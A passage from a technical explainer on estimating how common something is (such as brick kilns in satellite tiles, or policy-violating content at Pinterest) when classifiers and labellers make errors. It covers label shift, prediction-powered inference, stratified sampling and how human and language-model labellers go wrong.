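| 0.5 to 0.75 | 30% | 0.9% | 17.6% | 3.7% | 9% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 60% | 0.1% | 3% | 1.7% | 3% |

HDy, which picks the mixture closest to the observed bins, would give about 42,500 kiln tiles. Choosing the prevalence that makes the four shares most likely, as KDEy-ML and expectation maximisation do in finer detail, would give about 46,100. Both are only slightly better than the adjusted count's 48,600, because both treat the extra middling scores as a mix of the two known kinds of tile.

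The implied prevalences disagree so sharply that the team should reject all three estimates. The top bin also limits the number of kiln tiles to about 27,900, because it holds about 16,750 tiles and should contain 60% of all kiln tiles if kilns look the same as before.

The scores give no floor, however. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, show why with a short piece of algebra. Suppose the target contains known classes with shares π₁, π₂ and so on, plus a new class of unknown appearance with share α. Multiply every known share by any number ρ between 0 and 1, and raise the new class's share to

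1 − ρ(1 − α)

If we move items from the other classes into the new class and adjust its assumed appearance to match, the unlabelled data stay the same. With ρ at one half, region B would have 10,000 kiln tiles instead of 20,000, and the other 10,000 would be look-alikes. Without a further assumption, the scores are consistent with any number of kiln tiles from zero to 27,900.

If look-alikes score exactly like kilns, the disagreement between bins disappears, and there is no longer a useful ceiling. Statisticians call such a prevalence not identifiable because different values predict the same data, so no method can determine which is correct, even with more images of the same quality. Sharper images might make it possible to separate the two kinds of tile.

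### Open-set label shift

Some researchers have asked which extra assumptions would make the answer recoverable. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, introduced a setting in which the known classes can change in prevalence but not in appearance, and the target data can include one new class. Region B fits this setting if we treat its surplus look-alikes as the new class and keep the usual 2% among the known negatives.

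Garg and colleagues prove that the class shares can be recovered only if there are some features that the new class never has, and if the known classes can be told apart using those features. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. They give two stronger conditions, either of which is enough:

- **Strong positivity:** each known class has some features that no other class has, including the new one. Some kilns, for example, would have to be unmistakable.
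- **Separability:** the new class never shares any features with the known classes, and the known classes still differ enough to be told apart.

Look-alikes rule out separability almost by definition, so a kiln survey would have to rely on strong positivity, which requires a score so high that only kilns reach it. If 60% of known kilns score above that point, dividing the number of target tiles above it by 0.6 gives the number of kilns. In region B, this is the same calculation as the ceiling and gives 27,900. This is still 40% too high because some look-alikes reach the top bin, but it is much closer to the true count than 48,600.

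Their method, PULSE, first uses these near-pure bins to estimate the relative shares of the known classes. It then resamples the labelled data to match those shares and treats the target as a mixture of the resampled data and the new class. Finally, it alternates between estimating the new class's share and training a classifier to recognise that class.

On seven data sets of images, text, cells and medical pictures, PULSE's average error in estimating the new class's share of the target data ranged from 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points. A simpler approach, which estimates each known class separately and assigns the remainder to the new class, was off by 30 points on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, because the errors in the separate estimates added up. But the new class made up between 22% and 64% of the target data in these tests, so errors of several points were tolerable. Errors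 that large would make an estimate useless if the true prevalence were 2%.

Liu and colleagues replace the need for unmistakable items with an assumption about the shape of the data. They suppose that the distribution of features in each class, including the new one, equals that of a reference class multiplied by an exponential function:

f_k(x) = f₀(x) × exp(α_k + β_k · φ(x))

Here x is an item's features, φ(x) is the analyst's chosen summary of them, and α_k and β_k are numbers the method estimates for class k. Classes may overlap to any degree, provided that their β values differ. Unlike PULSE, the method also gives confidence intervals.

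In simulations where a new class made up 40% of the target, the method's estimate of that class's share was typically off by 4 percentage points, compared with about 10 for PULSE. The 95% intervals contained the true shares between 93% and 95% of the time. On data about mobile phones in four price ranges, with the most expensive range as the new class, the method estimated the new class's share at 41.4%, and the true share was 40%. PULSE came about as close, at 38.8%, but it estimated the three known classes at 11%, 13% and 37% when each was 20%.

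The simulated data fit the exponential formula exactly, and Liu and colleagues leave open what happens when real data do not. A kiln team would have to label some look-alikes to check whether the formula holds for them. If look-alikes have the same features as kilns, their β values are equal and the method fails, as the identifiability argument implies.

Both methods also need the known classes to look the same as before. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, prove that strong positivity is no longer enough once the known classes can change internally. Every algorithm then has cases where it is wrong at least half the time on average. Their method, CoLOR, tolerates such changes but requires the new class to be separable from the known ones. That requirement is reasonable for photographs of mountains among pictures of offices,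 but much less so for a new class that the classifier already confuses with kilns.

### Looking at the same place more than once

Ecologists have tried to remove false positives by making repeated visits. Occupancy models estimate the share of sites where a species lives, ψ, from several surveys of each site. The early versions allowed for missed animals but not for mistaken identifications. In 2006 Andrew Royle and William Link added a chance of false detection. If observers report the species on y of K visits, the probability of that particular record is

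ψ × d^y × (1 − d)^(K − y) + (1 − ψ) × e^y × (1 − e)^(K − y)

where d is the chance of a detection at an occupied site and e the chance at an empty one. Swapping d with e and ψ with 1 − ψ leaves the result unchanged, so the analyst also has to assume that d is larger than e.

The model works well when errors are independent from one visit to the next. If the kiln classifier wrongly flagged a new random 1% of empty tiles on each date, the team could photograph every tile on five dates and count only the tiles flagged at least three times. The count would include about ten of the 980,000 empty tiles and 99% of the kiln tiles.

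But a running track is still there on the next date. If the same fifth of region B's look-alikes triggered the classifier every time, about 30,000 of them would pass the test. The total would be about 50,000, no better than the adjusted count from a single image. Repeated recordings of bird song have the same problem if a second species with a similar call lives at the site.

In 2011 David Miller and colleagues extended these models to also use detections that observers had confirmed at some sites, for example by catching the animal. Confirmed records can show how often the uncertain ones are wrong, but only for the mix of species at the sites where someone checked.

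## Correcting an estimate with labels from the target population

In region B, look-alikes raised the adjusted count to 48,600 kiln tiles, when the true count was 20,000. The team can estimate the true count by labeling some of region B's own tiles. Labeling all one million is impractical, but a few thousand chosen at random are enough for a useful estimate.

### Why a random sample needs no assumption about shift

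A probability sample gives every item in the target population a known, non-zero chance of selection. In the simplest kind, every item has the same chance. If the team draws 2,000 of region B's tiles this way and trained people label them, about 40 will contain a kiln. The share of sampled tiles that contain a kiln is an unbiased estimate of the share in the region, with a 95% margin of error of ±0.61 percentage points, or about ±6,100 tiles.

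This estimate uses labels from the target population, so unlike the earlier corrections, it doesn't need anything to carry over from the validation set. Running tracks appear in the sample about as often as in the region, even if nobody on the team knows they are a problem.

The labels alone make no use of the classifier's million outputs. Several methods add that information without bringing back an assumption about shift.

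### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023. It starts from the classifier's total and uses the random sample to measure how far off that total is. Let Y be 1 for a tile with a kiln and 0 for any other, and let Ŷ be 1 for a flagged tile and 0 for an unflagged one. The labelling error, Ŷ − Y, is then 1 for a false positive, −1 for a missed kiln and 0 for a correct label. Over the whole region,

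average of Y = average of Ŷ − average of (Ŷ − Y)

The team knows the first term on the right exactly, because it ran the classifier on every tile. It estimates the second from the sample:

estimate = flagged share − average labelling error in the sample

The classifier flags 5.33% of region B's tiles. A sample of 2,000 tiles contains on average 70.6 false positives and 4 missed kilns, so the classifier overcounts by an average of 66.6 tiles, or 3.33% of the sample. Subtracting 3.33% from 5.33% gives the true prevalence, 2%.

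The method also works when some tiles have a higher chance of selection than others. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, write it in a form that shows why. If a tile has a chance π of selection, it contributes Ŷ when nobody labels it and Ŷ + (Y − Ŷ)/π when somebody does. Its average contribution over all the samples the team might draw is

Ŷ + π × (Y − Ŷ)/π = Y

The classifier's output cancels, however wrong it is. A bad classifier therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

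The precision of the PPI estimate depends on how much the classifier's errors vary. With n labelled tiles, its variance is Var(Ŷ − Y)/n, while the variance from the labels alone is p(1 − p)/n. In region B, Var(Ŷ − Y) is 0.036 and p(1 − p) is 0.020. The margin is ±0.83 points with PPI and ±0.61 with the labels alone, so adding a million classifier outputs made the estimate less precise.

This happens because the labels-only estimate depends on how many kilns fall in the sample, about 40, while PPI depends on how many errors do, about 75. Both are rare events, and the number of rare events in a sample varies more when more of them are expected. PPI therefore helps only if errors are rarer than positives, which roughly means a precision above 50%. Precision is 34% in region B. In region A, where it is 65%, PPI would narrow the margin to ±0.47.

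A tuned version of PPI gives a narrower interval than the labels alone whenever the map correlates positively with the truth. Lu, Bates and Wang (2024), whose software uses a tuned version, make this claim about PPI in *Quantifying uncertainty in area and regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps*. The claim is false for the basic formula, as Region B shows.

### Tuning the weight

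The tuned version, PPI++, starts from the labels and lets the classifier adjust them by a weight λ:

estimate = kiln share in sample + λ × (flagged share in region − flagged share in sample)

A weight of 0 gives the estimate from the labels alone, and a weight of 1 gives basic PPI. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight because the bracketed difference averages zero over repeated samples.

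Suppose that by chance 6% of the sampled tiles are flagged instead of 5.33%, and 2.3% contain a kiln. The sample has too many flagged tiles, so it probably has too many kilns as well. Basic PPI subtracts the whole surplus of 0.67 points, which gives 1.63%. But only about a third of region B's flagged tiles contain a kiln, so the correction should be only about a third of the surplus.

The weight that minimises the variance is

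λ = Cov(Y, Ŷ) / Var(Ŷ) = precision − share of unflagged tiles with a kiln

In region B, λ is 33.8% − 0.2%, or about 0.34, and the estimate in the example becomes 2.07%. If the unlabelled items do not greatly outnumber the labelled ones, the analyst also multiplies λ by the unlabelled share of all items. The variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)(1 − ρ²)/n, where ρ is the correlation between the classifier's outputs and the true classes. The margin for region B falls to ±0.52 percentage points. Estimating λ from the same labels adds a small error that shrinks as the sample grows.

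For yes-or-no labels, a simpler calculation gives almost the same answer. The team multiplies the number of flagged tiles by the precision in the sample, multiplies the number of unflagged tiles by the share of unflagged tiles in the sample that contain a kiln, and adds the two. In region B this gives 53,280 × 33.8% + 946,720 × 0.21%, or about 20,000. Lu and colleagues describe this calculation as common in remote sensing, where it is called the post-stratified estimator. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that with a large random sample it is as precise as PPI++ with the best weight, and that no other standard method can get a more precise estimate from yes-or-no outputs.

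### Comparison with the adjusted count

The team could instead use the 2,000 labels to measure tpr and fpr in region B and put them into the adjusted count. That would also remove the bias from look-alikes, but the margin would be ±0.96 points. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, even basic PPI is more precise than the adjusted count with the same labels, unless the classifier is perfect. The adjusted count is less precise because it uses the labels only to estimate the error rates, not the number of kilns in the sample, and then divides the remaining error by J.

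The difference in interval width between the adjusted count and PPI++ is largest for weak classifiers. Chen and colleagues simulated sets of 2,000 items with 20 to 200 labels. When tpr was 60% and fpr 40% (J = 0.2), the adjusted count's intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++. Tuning typically made PPI's intervals 35% to 55% narrower.

They also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, to estimate how often voters preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. Two language models acted as judges, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. A random tenth of the votes served as labels. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with the adjusted count, 35 to 44 with basic PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++. In three of the six comparisons, intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts never contained the true figure.

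Each comparison had only 41 to 49 labels, which alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges were too weak to narrow that interval, even with PPI++, which protects an estimate against a bad classifier but can't make the classifier informative.

The proof covers only the case where both methods use labels from the target population. If prior probability shift held, a team with 50,000 validation negatives could use the adjusted count to reach a margin of about ±0.1 points without labelling any new tiles. In region B, the same validation set would give a prevalence estimate of 4.86%, with a margin of less than ±0.2 points.

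### A labelling plan for region B

A simple random sample spends most of its labels on tiles that almost certainly contain no kiln. Only about 107 of the 2,000 would be flagged tiles, although these hold nine-tenths of the kilns. Stratified sampling divides the population into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. If W is a stratum's share of all tiles, k the share of its tiles that contain a kiln, and n the number of labels it receives, then

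estimate = sum of W × k

variance = sum of W² × k(1 − k)/n

Labeling 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged tiles gives a margin of ±0.31 points. The last column of the table shows how many randomly chosen tiles you would have to label to get the same margin without the classifier.

| Method, with 2,000 labels | 95% margin, in points | Margin in kiln tiles | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
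| Labels alone | ±0.61 | ±6,100 | 2,000 |
| Basic PPI | ±0.83 | ±8,300 | 1,080 |
| PPI++ | ±0.52 | ±5,200 | 2,820 |
| 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged | ±0.31 | ±3,100 | 7,760 |

The most efficient split gives each stratum labels in proportion to W × √(k(1 − k)), a rule that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. For region B, that means labeling about 730 flagged and 1,270 unflagged tiles, which only reduces the margin to ±0.30. An equal split is nearly as precise and doesn't require the team to know the shares in advance.

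The plan has four steps:

1. Run the finished classifier on every tile in region B, and keep the labels from the next steps out of its training data.
2. Use random numbers to draw 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged tiles.
3. Shuffle them together and have people label them without seeing the classifier's output.
4. Multiply the share of kilns in each group by the size of the group, and add the results.

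The 1,000 unflagged tiles will contain only about two kilns, each of which stands for 947 tiles in the region, and this group accounts for three-quarters of the variance. There is a 12% chance that the group contains no kilns, and the usual formula would then give about 18,000 ± 1,600, which excludes the true count. An exact binomial interval for the unflagged group avoids this. If the team finds two kilns there and 338 among the flagged tiles, the range for the total is lopsided, from about 17,600 to 25,100.

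The plan would also work if region B had no kilns. All 2,000 labels would then be negative, and the team could report that the region has at most about 3,000 kiln tiles, whereas the adjusted count gave 29,200.

### Results from satellite maps

Lu and colleagues tested these methods on maps, including in a simulation of maize in Iowa. They treated an existing crop map, on which maize covers 35% of the land, as the truth, then made degraded copies and corrected the estimate from each with 100 random labels. When they replaced 10% of the map's labels at random, PPI with 100 random labels was as precise as 578 random labels without the map. When they replaced all of the map's labels, PPI was only as precise as the 100 random labels alone. Another degraded map was correct at 86% of points but gave a maize area of 21% instead of 35%, and PPI removed that bias.

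The researchers also estimated how much of the Brazilian Amazon lost its forest between 2000 and 2015, using a map with 4.4 billion pixels and 1,386 labelled points. Every method gave an estimate between 5% and 6%. Each label added as much precision as 1.8 labels used without the map under PPI, 1.9 under the post-stratified estimator, and about 2.4 under stratified sampling. The uncorrected map was nearly right, but the researchers needed the labels to know this. They recommend that anyone who publishes a map also publish a random set of labels that were not used to make it.

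Many researchers use maps to study relationships rather than totals. The Amazon map on its own showed almost no link between deforestation and the steepness of the land, whereas every method that used the labels found less deforestation on steeper ground. Proctor, Carleton and Sum (2026), in *Parameter recovery using remotely sensed variables*, address this problem with multiple imputation, a standard technique for missing data. It treats the true value as missing wherever there is only a map:

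1. In the labelled places, fit a model that predicts the true value from the map value and the other variables in the study.
2. Use the model to fill in the missing true values many times, each time varying the model's coefficients within their uncertainty and adding random error.
3. Run the analysis on each completed data set and average the results. The final variance combines the average variance within the data sets with the variation between them.

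In tests on 42 pairs of variables, such as forest cover and income, 95% intervals from uncorrected satellite data rarely contained the target value, while intervals from multiple imputation contained it more than 90% of the time. Applying multiple imputation to four earlier studies changed their estimated effects by between −49% and +78%. These results concern continuous variables and the relationships between them, so they are not direct evidence about counts.

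Multiple imputation can use labels that aren't a random sample, but only if the true values are "missing at random", meaning that, once the model accounts for the observed data, whether a place has a label doesn't depend on its true value. A random sample guarantees this. Without one, the model must include every variable related to both the map's errors and the chance of having a label. To use region A's labels in region B, the kiln team would need something like a map of running tracks. Proctor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test the condition directly, because that would require the missing labels.

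### Sampling more where objects are likely

Importance sampling takes stratification further by giving every area its own chance of selection. If f is the number of objects in an area and q is the chance that a given draw selects it, the estimated total is the average of f/q over the draws. An area with twice the chance is drawn twice as often, so each draw of it counts half as much. If q were exactly proportional to f, every ratio would equal the total and one draw would be enough.

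*IS-COUNT* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) applies this to satellite images. High-resolution images of the entire United States would cost about $164 million. The method uses free maps of population or night-time lights to choose where to buy images. It can also use a fifth of its budget to learn a curve relating brightness to the number of objects. The table shows the average percentage error over 20 runs.

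| Objects | Share of area sampled | Uniform sampling | Night lights | Night lights with learned curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, United States | 0.01% | 7.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Cars, Nairobi region | 3.9% | 7.8 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Brick kilns, Bangladesh | 2% | 9.8 | 11.5 | 7.5 |
| Brick kilns, Bangladesh | 4% | 4.7 | 7.1 | 4.6 |

For buildings, about $16,000 of images gave an error close to 1%. For kilns, sampling by night lights was worse than uniform sampling, and the learned curve barely made up for this at the larger sample size. Kilns do not cluster where the lights are brightest, so a team estimating kiln counts needs a better way to choose where to sample.

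A classifier can be that guide if the images are already available. Perez, Maji and Sheldon (2023), in *DISCOUNT*, run a detector on every image and draw images in proportion to the number of objects it reports, g. People then count the objects in the drawn images:

estimated total = detector's total × average of f/g

If the detector reports 50,000 objects in total and the sampled images contain, on average, 0.4 times as many objects as it reported for them, the estimate is 20,000. The method adds a small amount to each detector count because every image that contains an object must have some chance of being selected.

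Perez and colleagues tested DISCount on two counting tasks. The detector's own total was off by about 149% for roosting birds on weather radar and 136% for buildings damaged in the 2018 tsunami at Palu, Indonesia. To reduce the error to 20%, DISCount needed about a third as many labeled images as uniform sampling and about 63% as many as IS-Count.

The headline saving is larger: 9 to 12 times less labelling work than uniform sampling. This figure also relies on the assumption that checking a detector's box takes 9 seconds, while drawing and checking a new one takes 34.5. That assumption holds only if people never need to add a box. If they only confirm or reject the detector's boxes, they will not count the buildings it missed, and the total will be too low.

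The intervals were also too narrow. On the bird data, 95% intervals contained the true count at most about 80% of the time. The ratio f/g is very large for an image with several objects but a detector count near zero. A small sample will usually contain no such image, so the ratios look less variable than they are. The two kilns among region B's unflagged tiles cause the same problem.

### Dividing labels among several questions

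An organisation that estimates many quantities has to divide its labels among them. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, extend Neyman's rule to this case. The number of labels for each question should be proportional to

√(importance × remaining variance / cost per label)

The remaining variance is the part that PPI++ cannot explain with the AI's predictions. It is unknown in advance, so the method estimates it as labels are collected. The method assigns each new label to the question where it could reduce the total error most for its cost, allowing for uncertainty.

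They tested it on a survey of more than 2,000 people, in which a language model also predicted each person's answers to 68 questions. The remaining variance ranged from 0.024 to 0.239 across questions, so at equal importance and cost the hardest question should get about three times as many labels as the easiest. The method matched the accuracy of an equal division with up to 4.5% fewer labels, so an equal division loses little in a survey like this one. In simulations where importance and cost also varied widely, the method needed up to 22.7% fewer labels.

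### Keeping the scores

The calculations for region B used only the classifier's yes-or-no outputs. If the team sorted its 2,000 random tiles into the four score bins used earlier and estimated the share of kilns in each, the margin would fall from ±0.52 to about ±0.45 points. The team would then need about a quarter fewer labels to reach ±0.52.

Wang and Li measured this kind of gain on three collections of text, covering opinion in the news, hate speech and protests. They compared using three language models' probabilities for every category with using only the most likely category. They were estimating relationships, such as how hate speech differs between websites, rather than totals. With basic PPI, keeping the probabilities reduced the typical error by 3% to 21%. With a correction that first learns how the outputs relate to human labels, the reduction was 0.6% to 4%. When there were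 few labels, this second reduction was equivalent to about 6% to 12% of the labels for news and protests, and 0% to 6% for hate speech.

Without human labels, the probabilities do better than the single categories in only five of nine comparisons. They are useful as extra information for a correction, but not as a substitute for one.

Some systems predict a whole distribution, such as a probability for every possible wine rating. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) shows when using the whole distribution can make an estimate more precise than using only its average. For estimating a mean, it helps only if some other feature of the distribution, such as its spread, helps predict the average's error. A yes-or-no class has no such feature, because a single probability describes its whole distribution. A team detecting kilns therefore gains nothing beyond what the probability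 score already provides, but a team predicting the number of buildings in each tile might get a more precise estimate.

Stratifying by score gives an even smaller calculated margin for region B, ±0.23 points with 500 labels in each of the four bins, but that margin can be misleading. The lowest bin holds 873,000 tiles, of which only 400 contain a kiln, so a sample of 500 will usually find none. That result is also compatible with about 5,200 missed kilns. A team that concentrates its labels on high scores has to assume that the classifier rarely misses a kiln, because it has too few labels on low-scoring tiles to check.

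### When the guarantee fails

The 2,000 labels don't depend on the classifier. If the team improves its classifier, it can reuse them to correct the new total for the same images, as long as it didn't train on them. It can't use them for next year's images, because both the kilns and the classifier's errors may have changed. Perez and colleagues corrected bird counts at radar stations more accurately with fewer than ten newly checked days per station than with an old curve learned from 15 days of one year at each station.

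A sample that is large enough for a region can be far too small for its districts. If region B consisted of 50 similar districts, each would get about 20 flagged and 20 unflagged tiles, and the margin of error for its prevalence would be about ±2.2 points around an estimate of 2%. A version of DISCount draws one sample for the whole area and reuses it for every district. If a district accounts for 5% of the detector's total count and the sample contains 40 images, there is a 13% chance that none of them comes from that district. The method then estimates the district's count as zero.

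The most serious failure comes from convenience samples, such as tiles that volunteers chose or labels left over from another project. Nobody knows each tile's chance of selection, so the team can't weight the labels properly, and adding more of them only narrows the interval around a wrong value. Ye and colleagues warn that PPI++ can be biased if the labelled and unlabelled items come from different populations. Correcting region B's total with a random sample from region A would give 45,500 kiln tiles with basic PPI and 36,400 with PPI++.

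Even a random sample can become partly a convenience sample if people skip difficult tiles. Suppose cloud hides 100 of the 2,000 random tiles and the rest contain 40 kilns. Without an assumption about the hidden tiles, the prevalence could be anywhere from 2% to 7%, before allowing for sampling error.

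## Measuring rare things when the reference labels are also imperfect

If 0.1% of a region's tiles contain a kiln, a random sample of 2,000 tiles will include about two with kilns. If the labellers also mistake one empty tile in a thousand for a kiln, they will add about two more, doubling the estimate. Corrections that use labels from the target population don't remove this error, because they treat those labels as the truth.

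The image-sharing site Pinterest faces both difficulties. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates each day how much of what its users see breaks its content rules. The system has run for more than a year, typically with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy.

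### How Pinterest samples and labels

Pinterest measures the share of views that go to violating content, not the share of items that violate a policy. If C is the number of views an item received that day, and Y is 1 if it breaks the policy and 0 otherwise, then

prevalence = sum of (C × Y) / sum of C

Prevalence here is the share of views that go to items that break the policy, so items with no views don't affect it. If one item in 1,000 breaks the policy but receives 5% of all views, the prevalence is 5%, not 0.1%.

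Because violations are rare, Pinterest uses risk scores from its existing safety models to decide what to label. In its usual configuration, an item's chance of selection is proportional to C × (s + ε), where s is its risk score and ε is a small constant that keeps the chance above zero. Items without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median. As in other importance sampling, the estimate divides each sampled item's views by its chance of selection. The views cancel, which leaves

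estimate = sum of Y/(s + ε) / sum of 1/(s + ε)

with both sums taken over the sampled items. Ignoring ε, an item with a score of 0.5 is 50 times as likely to enter the sample as an equally popular item with a score of 0.01, but it counts for only a fiftieth as much. The scores therefore change which items people or models label, but not the prevalence that the estimate aims at.

For three policies, using the scores raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times over sampling by views alone. Poor scores make the estimate less precise without biasing it. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the scores in a simulation, the confidence interval became 63% wider, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value. Relying too heavily on the scores also reduces precision. Raising them to the fourth power made a fifth of the sample positive but nearly tripled the width of the interval,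 because a few items with tiny scores and huge weights dominated the estimate.

A language model then labels the sample. It receives the images, any text and a description of the policy, and returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. Before launching a metric, Pinterest compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, people check a random part of the daily sample. Outsiders can examine the method but not the prevalence figures, which Pinterest keeps confidential.

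### How a tiny error rate fills the count

Reweighting removes the influence of the risk scores, but not the labeller's mistakes. The flagged-share identity applies to the labeller as it does to any other classifier. The table shows the result for a labeller with a tpr of 90% and an fpr of 0.1%.

| True prevalence | Measured prevalence | Measured positives that are false | Measured relative to true |
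|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00% | 10% | about equal |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 53% | 1.9 times |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 92% | 10.9 times |

Dobi and colleagues warn about the case in the middle row, where prevalence is 0.1% and an fpr of 0.1% makes about half of the measured positives false. Missed violations distort the count much less, since a tpr of 90% lowers it by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts to minimise the fpr while keeping the tpr acceptable.

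An fpr this low is hard to measure. A random sample of 10,000 negatives would contain about ten false positives, which gives a margin of error of ±0.06 percentage points, more than half the true prevalence in the middle row. Narrowing the margin to ±0.01 points would take about 380,000 negatives.

The fpr must also be averaged over views. Suppose the labeller wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless viral posts and 0.05% of other harmless posts. If viral posts make up 1% of harmless posts but receive 20% of the views of harmless posts, the fpr is about 0.05% per post and 0.14% per view. Pinterest avoids this mismatch by sampling and weighting its validation items the same way as its daily sample.

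### Corrections, sudden rises and borderline content

Pinterest normally reports the measured prevalence uncorrected. It switches to the adjusted count when the estimated false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between the model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric should detect. For three example policies, that change is 5% to 6.5% of the average level. The first condition alone would be too lax, because false positives could grow to nearly a tenth of the total before it applied, and that growth would be large enough to look like a real increase.

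Both conditions require a lot of checking. At a measured prevalence of 0.1%, the first condition applies at a false positive rate of 0.01%. To be confident that the rate is lower than that, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 negatives and find no false positives.

Because labeller errors tend to push the measured prevalence of a rare violation upwards, Pinterest treats a sudden rise as suspect. It relabels the same items and sends the positives that contribute most to the estimate to specialists. Under Pinterest's weights, these are the items to which its safety models gave low risk scores, so false positives among them distort the estimate most. If the specialists confirm a labelling problem, the team measures the error rates again and corrects the estimates for the affected days. A team should check sudden falls in the same way, because checking only rises would remove false positives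 from days with high estimates but leave missed violations on days with low ones.

The specialists typically find that the false positives are borderline rather than harmless. Dobi and colleagues argue that an inflated figure therefore still reflects a worse experience for users, but they count these items as errors because the metric follows the written policy. They don't publish a breakdown of the false positives.

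Borderline posts resemble violations, and they can become more common while violations do not. Suppose they receive 1% of non-violating views, and the labeller flags 10% of those views and no other non-violating ones. The false positive rate is then 0.1%. If the borderline share doubles, the measured prevalence in the middle row of the table rises from 0.19% to 0.29%, although users see no more violations.

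### When people are the reference

Human reviewers also make mistakes. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers and language models on adult content that specialists had labelled. The majority vote of three non-specialists had an fpr 2.8 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's and a tpr 4 points higher. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with one of the prompts tested, had a tpr 22.5 points higher than a single reviewer's but an fpr 47.7 points higher. The test set had roughly as many positives as negatives and deliberately included difficult cases, so these differences would be much smaller in the daily sample, where most content is easy to judge.

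Human error rates also depend on how common people expect positives to be. People miss more positives when positives are rare and raise more false alarms when they are common, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for prizes by labelling medical images.

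The participants looked for blasts, a type of cancerous white blood cell. A third of the images had known answers, which the app revealed after each judgement. Blasts appeared in 20% of these feedback images for some groups and in 50% for others. They always appeared in 20% of the remaining images, whose labels the researchers wanted. Half of the groups answered yes or no, and the others gave a probability.

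When 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the other cells. When 50% of the feedback images showed blasts, individuals missed fewer blasts but wrongly flagged more of the other cells, even though blasts were equally common in the images the two groups labelled. Combining nine yes-or-no answers per image still left 28% of blasts undetected in the 20% group.

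Adding annotators can increase the number of misses. In an earlier laboratory experiment, students who knew that only 10% of the images showed blasts missed 51.1% of the blasts on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed more. If each of three voters independently detects a blast with probability d, the majority detects it with probability d³ + 3d²(1 − d), which is lower than d whenever d is below one half.

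Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, asked 803 people to judge skin lesions, of which 20% or 50% were melanomas. With feedback, people were more likely to miss a melanoma when melanomas were rarer. Without feedback, the difference reversed but was not significant. The students in the laboratory experiment also had no feedback during the main task, but the researchers had told them the share of blasts. Together, the results suggest that the bias comes from expecting positives to be rare, an expectation people can learn from feedback or instructions.

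Epping and colleagues got the fewest misses in the 20% group by collecting probabilities and recalibrating them, using the images with known answers. Their formula adjusts the log-odds of each probability:

new log-odds = α × old log-odds + β

Fitting α and β first for each person and then for the averaged judgements reduced misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Labels with those error rates would give an estimate of 20.6% when the true prevalence is 20%, but 3.1% when it is 0.1%, which is 31 times the true value.

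Balanced feedback also reduces misses and increases false alarms. That may be worthwhile in a hospital, but it makes an uncorrected count of something rare less accurate. Epping and colleagues recommend training annotators on one set of known items and monitoring them with another that has the same prevalence as the real data.

High agreement between annotators is weak evidence that their labels are right. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that when positives are rare, two annotators can agree on nearly every item because both usually say no. If each flags 1% of the items but never the same ones, they still agree on 98%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is about −0.01 here. Tian and colleagues treat a low kappa as a sign of an ambiguous policy or poor training. If kappa is high but the labels differ from specialists' labels, they suspect the annotators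 share a misunderstanding.

### Estimating error rates without trusted labels

An analyst with no trusted labels can ask a judge, often a language model, to label each item several times, then infer the error rates from the pattern of answers. A latent class model does this by treating the true class as unknown. If repeated answers about an item were independent, the number of yes answers, k out of N, would follow

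P(k) = p × Bin(k; N, tpr) + (1 − p) × Bin(k; N, fpr)

where Bin is the binomial probability of k yes answers. With ten answers, a tpr of 90% and an fpr of 15%, positives would mostly get about nine yes answers and negatives one or two. The sizes of the two clusters would give the prevalence.

Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, found that repeated answers are far from independent. Seven language models judged whether 250 responses to reasoning questions were correct, ten times each and with three different prompts. If ρ is the correlation between two answers about the same item, N answers are worth

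N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent answers. For the 150 items drawn from a test set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, ten answers were worth only 1.07 to 1.81. Asking more often barely helps, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ. If Pinterest's labeller behaves similarly, labelling a suspicious item again will rarely expose a false positive.

The standard model wrongly treats this consistency as accuracy. It underestimated the judge's total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and data set, and none of its 95% intervals for the false positive rate contained the value calculated from human labels.

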